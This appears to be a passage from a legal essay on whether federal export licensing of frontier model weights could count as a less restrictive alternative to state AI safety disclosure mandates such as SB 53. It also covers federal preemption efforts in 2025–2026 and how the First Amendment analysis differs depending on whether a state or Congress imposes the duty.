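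Unlike a state, Congress could order BIS to require licences for exports of frontier model weights, so a developer challenging a federal mandate could reasonably call licensing an available alternative. It is harder to say whether a court should give any weight to a rule that officials have abandoned, or to a power they use only when they choose.

The weights control in the diffusion rule is unusual because the rule was still legally in effect a year after the Commerce Department announced its withdrawal. A developer could argue that the government has a complete alternative in its own regulations and only needs to enforce it. *Playboy* and *Boos* both help that argument, because in each case the Supreme Court accepted an alternative that had not been fully put into practice.

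The government would reply that it considered and rejected the rule. A similar reply about a rejected security agreement worked in *TikTok*, but it is less convincing here, because the Commerce Department mostly complained that the diffusion rule was bureaucratic and would hold back American innovation. Neither complaint is evidence that the rule would fail to keep weights from dangerous people. Under strict scrutiny, the government would need such evidence, which it could hardly have for a rule it never enforced. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court would be more likely to accept a reasonable judgement that the rule was unworkable.

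A discretionary power is a weaker alternative to a safety mandate than a written rule would be. BIS lifted its order against Anthropic after 18 days, whereas a safety mandate applies to every covered developer until the legislature repeals it. A court comparing the two would have to guess how often future officials would use the power, and the reversals on chip sales make that hard to predict.

Congress could remove the discretion by fixing the controls in a statute, but the President could then no longer adjust them to suit foreign policy. In *Crosby*, the Supreme Court put great weight on the President's freedom to tighten or ease sanctions as relations with Burma changed. *Crosby* was not a free speech case, but it helps explain why a judge might hesitate to influence foreign policy by pushing Congress towards permanent export controls just to relieve a domestic publisher of a reporting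 duty.

### What happens after the mandate falls

If a court rules for the developer, it can bar officials from enforcing the mandate, but it cannot write an export rule or order Congress to pass one. BIS would not be a party to a suit against California's attorney general.

This was less of a problem in *Playboy*, because families could ask for free blocking the day after the court struck down the late-night rule. If a court struck down a safety mandate in favour of weights licensing, nothing would replace the mandate until the government acted. The court could postpone its order to give Congress time to legislate, but Congress might not do so before the order took effect.

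The gap does not save a law that fails strict scrutiny, since the government may not constitutionally burden speech merely because it has neglected a better option. But the gap could matter before trial, when a judge deciding whether to block the law also considers the balance of hardships and the public interest, as Molloy did in Montana. A judge who thinks the alternative may never be put in place has a reason to leave the mandate in force until trial.

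### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

The distinction between state and federal mandates may not last, because both the President and members of Congress want to override state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order could not repeal any of them, because instructing federal officials to oppose a state law does not cancel it.

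The administration's actions since then have mostly concerned other kinds of AI law. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that in July 2026 the administration published a proposal against state laws it considered ideological. The proposal named a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed. In August, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A statement of interest gives the federal government's views in a case between other parties.

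Congress could go much further. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft on catastrophic risk. According to Law360, it would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. California might argue that the bar does not cover a report that a developer publishes when it deploys a model, though a court could easily disagree. A safety group objected that the draft would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

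A Senate draft would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiators' plans to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

If Congress replaced the state laws with a power to block model releases, the export control argument would be stronger for two reasons. The new mandate would burden speech far more than SB 53 does, assuming that models or their outputs count as speech. And the federal government, which controls exports, would be defending the mandate.

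### Why preemption is a separate ground

A developer challenging SB 53 could plead both preemption and free speech, as TikTok did in Montana, but courts apply different tests to the two claims. Preemption depends on whether the state law conflicts with federal law or intrudes on a federal field, not on whether it burdens speech. Under *Garamendi*, a court deciding preemption should not consider which government's approach works better, but a court applying strict scrutiny to a free speech claim has to.

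Preemption and the First Amendment also differ in their consequences. Preemption can remove duties that do not affect speech, such as an order to guard model weights, and Congress can undo it by passing a law that permits state regulation. The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so Congress could not make a state law that violated it valid, or avoid the problem by enacting the same duty itself.

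The two claims can even undermine each other. A developer would argue that California has intruded on foreign affairs because only the federal government may decide which countries receive American technology. California could then cite that argument against the developer when it proposes export controls as an alternative the state should have used.

### The same duty from California and from Congress

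Suppose a law requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing a new model. A developer sues, and the court applies strict scrutiny. The developer argues that the government could license exports of chips and closed weights instead.

If California enacted the duty, its attorney general would answer that *Crosby* prevents the state from licensing exports. The developer would then have to rely on the federal chip controls already in force. Those controls would do nothing if an American misused the model or the developer lost control of it, so the export control argument would probably fail. California could still lose the case, because the developer could propose that companies send their summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, an alternative the state could adopt without federal help.

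If Congress enacted the duty in the same words, it could not claim that export licences were beyond its power. The court would then compare burdens and effectiveness, and the government would have to prove that licences would prevent fewer catastrophes of the kind the law addresses than the duty would. The government could probably prove this if Congress had said it was concerned about accidents and misuse at home, but less easily if the only stated aim was to keep dangerous AI from China.
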